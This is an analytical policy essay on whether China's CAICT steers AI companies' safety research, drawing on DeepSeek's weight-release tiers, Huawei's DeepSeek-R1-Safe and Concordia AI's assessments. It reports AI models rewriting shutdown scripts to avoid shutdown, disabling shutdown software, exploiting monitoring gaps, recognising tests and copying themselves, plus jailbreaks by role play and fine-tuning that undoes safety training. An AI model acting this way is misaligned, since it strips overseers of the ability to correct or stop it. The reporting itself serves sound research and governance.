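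This assumes that the early research fits the final rule. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that research on the wrong problem is worthless. Starting early is then cheaper only if 34pq is greater than 10. If the rule has a 50 per cent chance of being introduced and the research has a 50 per cent chance of fitting it, 34pq is 8.5, so the company should wait. For example, a company that built a tool in 2021 to find discriminatory user tags would have been preparing for a requirement that was dropped from the final text.

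A detailed test is therefore a better reason to begin research than a general pledge. Engineers can see from the test what a regulator might measure, which raises q, while a pledge to "strengthen defences" could lead to almost any requirement. For this reason, the committee's technical requirements for news recommendations were probably more useful to companies than its pledge.

A binding rule can also prompt research that its drafters did not specify. The recommendation rules require companies to explain algorithms that have a major influence on users' rights and interests. Carnegie Endowment (2022) suggested that such provisions could lead Chinese companies to try new explainability methods. This prediction was about a binding rule and did not depend on AIIA's pledge.

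The clearest example of regulation changing engineers' priorities came from the delivery platforms. In July 2022, four months after the recommendation rules took effect, an engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that improving the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan reported that its system now calculated four estimates of the delivery time and gave drivers the longest. The company was responding to public anger and a series of government orders. None of the three promises that Sheehan reports from the committee's pledge mentioned delivery drivers.

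## Does CAICT decide what companies research?

The delivery platforms had an obvious reason to improve their algorithms. CAICT's influence on research is harder to identify, because companies that study a problem CAICT has named usually have other reasons to study it.

### What counts as steering

CAICT steers a company's research only if the company would otherwise have done the work later, on a smaller scale or not at all. Its effect is the difference between the effort the company puts into a problem and the effort it would have made if CAICT had done nothing. For example, if a company has 12 engineers working on hallucination after CAICT tests its model, and 10 of them would have worked on it anyway, CAICT's effect is two engineers.

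Nobody can observe E₀, so researchers have to estimate it from the timing of a project, similar companies that had less contact with CAICT, or what people inside the company say. The effect can also be negative for some problems. If the two extra engineers had previously studied whether agents resist being shut down, CAICT would have reduced the company's research on loss of control.

CAICT sometimes describes what companies already do, as it did with Ant Group's filters in its January 2026 report. This is easy to confuse with steering their research.

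CAICT also introduces Chinese readers to foreign practice. It writes in the preface to its December 2024 risk report that it drew widely on international initiatives, the efforts of individual economies and industry practice. This steers research only if companies would not have found the ideas themselves. Alibaba's researchers can read an Anthropic paper the day it comes out, but a regional bank's software team may never hear of it.

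Finally, a document can be a signal to foreign audiences. CnAISDA's 2025 framework could persuade diplomats that Chinese companies take safety seriously, even if it changed no company's research plans.

### The case for steering

The claim that CAICT steers research has four premises:

1. CAICT's documents carry the ministry's backing.
2. They name particular research problems.
3. Companies then work on those problems.
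4. The companies would not have done this work otherwise, or would have done it later or less.

The ministry's backing helps explain why a company would listen, but even without that backing, a company might respond to a bad score because its customers could find the same fault.

There is good evidence that MIIT backs CAICT. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided CAICT's 2020 security framework, and CAICT drafts standards for the ministry. But in July 2026 a second MIIT institute began building a rival safety benchmark, so companies cannot assume that CAICT's agenda is the ministry's only one. CAICT also passes on the State Council's priorities. The preface to its January 2026 report begins with the State Council's August 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy, and CAICT says it has distilled the year's broad requirements for AI governance. A company that follows the report may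 therefore be responding to State Council policy, which it could do without CAICT.

CAICT does name research problems. Its 2021 white paper recommended federated learning and differential privacy, and its tests of coding models cover 13 methods of attack, which is specific enough for an engineer to act on. CAICT is much vaguer about frontier risk, so the case that it decides what companies research is weakest there. Many of the specific problems were also well known before CAICT named them, so companies could have found them in the academic literature.

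Chinese companies work on hallucination, guardrails and insecure code, but it is hard to show that they do so in response to CAICT. A company paper would be direct evidence if it reported a score on CAICT's benchmark or described a method for improving that score.

Two documents from November 2026 allow a small check of CAICT's influence on company research, because one Chinese developer co-wrote the first and another paid for the second. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) explains how a developer should decide whether to publish a model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run and modify it. Five of its contributors are from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. Its chapters on identifying risks, setting thresholds and testing models cite OpenAI, Meta, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a UN scientific panel, but nothing by CAICT or AIIA.

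The second document is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. Concordia AI's summary names two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and neither is CAICT's.

The result is zero out of two, but the sample is tiny, and Concordia AI, which has its own risk framework to promote, worked on both documents. Papers about hallucination or secure code would be a fairer test, since CAICT has done more on those subjects. Companies may also respond to CAICT without publishing anything. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors are less willing to accept a model that seems risky. A company that learned of a fault from CAICT would therefore have good reason to fix it quietly.

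The premise with the least support is that companies would not have done the research without CAICT. In the clearest case of CAICT's influence, companies described their safety practices on its website in July 2025. They were very unlikely to have written those entries if CAICT had not asked, but the entries were disclosures, not research. Research projects that a company began because of a CAICT report or score are much harder to find. The argument that CAICT steers research therefore depends on how well other explanations account for the same work.

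### Companies that help to write the agenda

JD co-wrote the 2021 white paper a year after publishing a list of its own, and three of its employees later contributed to the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on AI standards. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped with the January 2026 report.

When a company works on a problem that it helped put into a CAICT document, the document is weak evidence that CAICT steered the company's research. The company may have proposed the problem because its engineers were already studying it.

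This objection applies mainly to the companies that took part. Suppose Tencent describes its tool for finding flaws in AI software, CAICT includes it in a report, and a small software company reads the report and builds something similar. CAICT has then influenced what the small company built, although it only recorded work Tencent had already done. Most of AIIA's members do not build the most capable models, so CAICT may have more influence over companies whose research matters less for frontier risk.

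A company that helped write a document could still change its plans because of the final version. For example, a safety manager at Baidu who struggled to persuade other departments could show the board a report from a ministry institute and ask for money to follow its advice. If the board agreed only because of the report, CAICT would have increased the company's research, even though Baidu's own staff had helped write the advice. This is plausible, but only people inside a company could confirm it.

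### DeepSeek-R1-Safe and political content

In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model designed to refuse harmful requests more reliably. They started with R1, whose weights DeepSeek had published, and trained it further on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part.

Reuters reported Huawei's test results. The model resisted nearly 100 per cent of ordinary harmful requests, including those involving toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal acts. Its success rate fell to about 40 per cent when testers disguised the requests with role play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei gave the model an overall score of 83 per cent and said this was 8 to 15 per cent better than models such as the original R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-235B. The extra training reduced the model's general performance by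 less than 1 per cent.

The overall score probably depends on the mix of requests. If it is a weighted average of the two success rates, about 72 per cent of the requests must be ordinary, because 0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 is about 83. An equal mix of ordinary and disguised requests would give only 70 per cent. Huawei has therefore made great progress against users who ask directly, but much less against those who try to trick the model.

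CAICT tests models in a similar way, with forbidden requests and disguised versions of them. Huawei had also signed AIIA's six promises, but those do not cover political content. CAC's requirements do, and any business that wanted to build a public chatbot on R1 would have to meet them, so these businesses were obvious customers for a politically safer R1.

Huawei also had a commercial reason to do the work, because it sells Ascend chips and the project showed that the chips could train a large model. CAC's rules and Huawei's chip business explain the research well without CAICT. CAICT's tests may have influenced the choice of attacks, but Huawei's reported results contain no sign of this.

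CAC's rules also require companies to do technical work in other areas. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), deepfake services must remove illegal or harmful synthetic content, keep records and promptly report the incident to CAC and other authorities. A service with millions of users cannot check every video by hand, so it needs software that detects such content. CAICT may help a company test the software, but the company would need the software even without CAICT.

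### DeepSeek's policy on releasing models

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary of 3 December 2026 covers four kinds of frontier risk, which DeepSeek calls "systemic risk": cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means using AI to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. Liu reports that DeepSeek's account of loss of control includes people losing the ability to guide a model reliably, modify it or shut it down.

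DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own online services and whether to publish its weights. Online, it can add external filters to the model. People who download the weights can run the model without those filters, so DeepSeek removes them when it tests any model it plans to release openly.

DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities in each of the four risk areas with those of the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. The comparison determines the model's tier. The table combines details from ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global.

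| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the applicable safety assessment |
| **L2** | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Compare the risks with its red lines, reduce them, test without filters, consider a staged release and get approval from its ethics committee |
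| **L3** | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show and record a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get the committee's approval |

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2 for cyberattacks, even if it is in L1 for everything else. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model falls to L1. It is just as good at cyberattacks as before, but releasing it would now add less to what criminals can already download.

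This is a sensible way to measure the extra harm from one release. But if every developer used the same method, each could justify a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the last one released. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable.

The tiers also depend more on what a model can do than on what it tends to do. According to Liu, DeepSeek itself distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. In Concordia AI's assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested, which would probably put it in L1 throughout. Yet when Concordia AI ran it without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails.

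Those percentages may be unreliable because the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test. They still describe a fault that a ranking by ability would miss, so DeepSeek would have to rely on its general safety assessment to catch it.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models.

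### Where DeepSeek's ideas came from

DeepSeek signed AIIA's commitments in 2024, so its policy is a good place to look for CAICT's influence. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026. That report doesn't mention CAICT or AIIA, and neither do the accounts by Liu, Yicai Global and TechNode (*DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). News reports rarely list all of a document's references, so it is unclear whether the policy also cites CAICT.

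Framework 2.0 has six stages. A developer identifies the risks of a model, sets thresholds, tests the model, evaluates the results, reduces the risks and assigns responsibility for the whole process. The thresholds include red lines and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is approaching a red line.

In the first version of the framework, from July 2025, one red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, for example, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Developers test for this danger with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which asks about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on the model's development or release.

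Tse and colleagues adapted Framework 2.0 for open-weight models by sorting them into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green-zone models with ordinary precautions. They restrict access to yellow-zone models or release them in stages, and they suspend the release of red-zone models. Like DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues also recommend more demanding tests for models that match or exceed the best closed ones.

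Tse and colleagues also write that developers should often ask which release channel is appropriate, instead of simply whether to release a model. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy in nearly the same terms. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI's tests and published its policy about a week after the results, so the two organisations were in contact. Concordia AI may have influenced the policy, but DeepSeek's plans could equally have influenced the advice.

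Even this framework is not clear evidence of steering. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, first to vetted security partners, then more widely, and finally as open weights. Tse and colleagues, who include Zhipu staff, then used the release as an example, so in that case they were describing something a company had already done.

The ideas behind the framework also came partly from abroad. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) set out the idea of a yellow line as a way to complement and extend frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory also used testing software from the British AI safety institute for its evaluations, according to AI Frontiers.

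The best argument that CAICT influenced DeepSeek's policy is that CAICT referred the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in early 2025, which may be how DeepSeek's managers first became interested in thresholds. But DeepSeek's researchers follow their American competitors closely and could have read the frameworks themselves. DeepSeek also published its policy more than a year and a half later, which left plenty of time for other influences.

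### How far each institution reaches

CAICT's promises and tests reach more companies than Framework 2.0, which has visibly influenced mainly the policies of Zhipu and DeepSeek. But these two companies build some of the strongest open-weight models, and the framework gives them thresholds for severe risks, which CAICT's 2026 scheme lacks.

The version for open weights also includes difficult research problems for engineers. Tse and colleagues explain that a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but attackers have recovered it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models in this way before publishing the weights.

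A retraining test is harder to pass than DeepSeek's test without filters. A model might still refuse to explain how to make a pathogen when its developer removes the outside filters, but give the explanation after a user retrains it. The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention a retraining test. If DeepSeek adopted one, it would probably need new methods for a very capable model to pass.

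One promising method is to remove hazardous material from the training data, since users cannot easily recover knowledge that a model never learned. But users can still give the model dangerous documents or let it search for them, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities. A company that followed this agenda would have reason to fund work on both problems.

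Other Chinese institutions also study frontier risk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for it. The researchers work at institutions including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none lists a major AI company as an affiliation.

Some of these institutions publish results about named models, while CAICT usually keeps the names secret. According to DIGITIMES, Shanghai AI Laboratory singled out two DeepSeek models when it warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. The model also exploited gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions during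 long tasks, although its safety controls were stronger than earlier versions'.

Five weeks after AsiaOne's report, DeepSeek published a policy that covers loss of control. DeepSeek probably started working on it before the report appeared, so the timing alone does not show that the bad publicity caused it. Still, journalists and customers could now ask DeepSeek about a specific fault in its model, which they could not do with CAICT's anonymous results.

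### Foreign rules and customers

DeepSeek's four risk areas are nearly the same as those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), an American organisation that tests advanced AI, based a template for company safety frameworks on the code. The template's four headings match DeepSeek's risk areas, except that it adds radiological and nuclear dangers to the chemical and biological ones. "Systemic risk" is also the AI Act's term.

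Framework 2.0 has similar categories, so the overlap does not prove that DeepSeek copied the European text. But a Chinese company that wants European customers has good reason to use categories those customers recognise. Tse and colleagues note that the EU code requires developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents.

The *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from CESI, MIIT's electronics standards institute, says the EU's AI Act has already created a "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere adopt European rules to keep selling in Europe. CESI also thought the EU was shifting its focus to innovation and competitiveness, so it did not necessarily expect this pressure to grow.

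Foreign customers have their own concerns. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators and national authorities worry about businesses that adopt such tools taking on serious risks without realising it. A Chinese developer can respond by publishing a policy and paying for an outside test.

DeepSeek's choice of Concordia AI as its tester fits this explanation. Concordia AI designed the tests and interpreted the results, DeepSeek could not revise or veto them, and the two agreed the fee in advance. The European AI Office had selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. A foreign buyer would probably find a report from Concordia AI more useful than a CAICT certificate. DeepSeek has not given this as its reason, and it may have chosen the group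 with the most suitable tests.

Company policies of this kind are also much more common outside mainland China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published one before DeepSeek did, including companies from the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore have adopted the idea from any of these competitors.

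### Signals from above CAICT

Chinese companies also watch the country's top leaders, who have put more emphasis on safety and control. In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for better measures to "guard against loss of control", according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. "Control" has other meanings in Chinese politics besides keeping a rogue AI in check, but a company would still be unwise to ignore the speech, which carries far more authority than a CAICT report.

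TC260 gives companies more detail and has closer links to the regulator that can block a product. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a new standards roadmap. DeepSeek's policy covers both risks.

Tech Policy Press points out that the government can also directly stop companies from publishing model weights, but allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* discusses signs that the government may now treat models differently according to their risk.

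DeepSeek has built much of its reputation on open weights, so a general ban on releasing them would hurt it badly. By holding back only its most dangerous models, it could try to persuade officials that no ban is necessary. This would explain why its policy is strictest on releasing weights, and why it combined the new restrictions with an argument that open models help research, economic innovation and society's defences. DeepSeek may have had several of these motives at once, and CAICT may not have prompted any of them.

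### How to measure CAICT's effect

CAICT is well placed to measure its own influence because it knows which companies received which scores. Its November 2026 sycophancy test would be a convenient place to start, since many of the models had room to improve.

Suppose an outside group measures sycophancy in ten models that CAICT tested and ten similar models that it did not, then measures their successors six months later. If the average rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent in the tested group and from 20 to 14 per cent in the other, CAICT's test might account for the extra four-percentage-point improvement. If both groups improve by ten points, pressure from customers or better training methods are more likely causes.

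The comparison would be misleading if companies that already cared about sycophancy were more willing to take CAICT's test. In a future round, CAICT could avoid this problem by testing every model, then giving a random half of the companies their scores immediately and the rest their scores six months later. Any large difference between the two groups would then probably come from knowing the score. CAICT should tell every company about serious security flaws immediately, but a delay would do less harm with a problem such as mild sycophancy.

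This experiment would measure the effect of CAICT's scores, but not of its reports or promises, which reach every company at the same time. To study those, researchers could interview engineers, as Sheehan did at a delivery platform, and ask when a project began, who proposed it and which documents they used to justify its budget. Interviews at Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek could show whether their safety teams use CAICT's reports to plan research or read them only after planning it.
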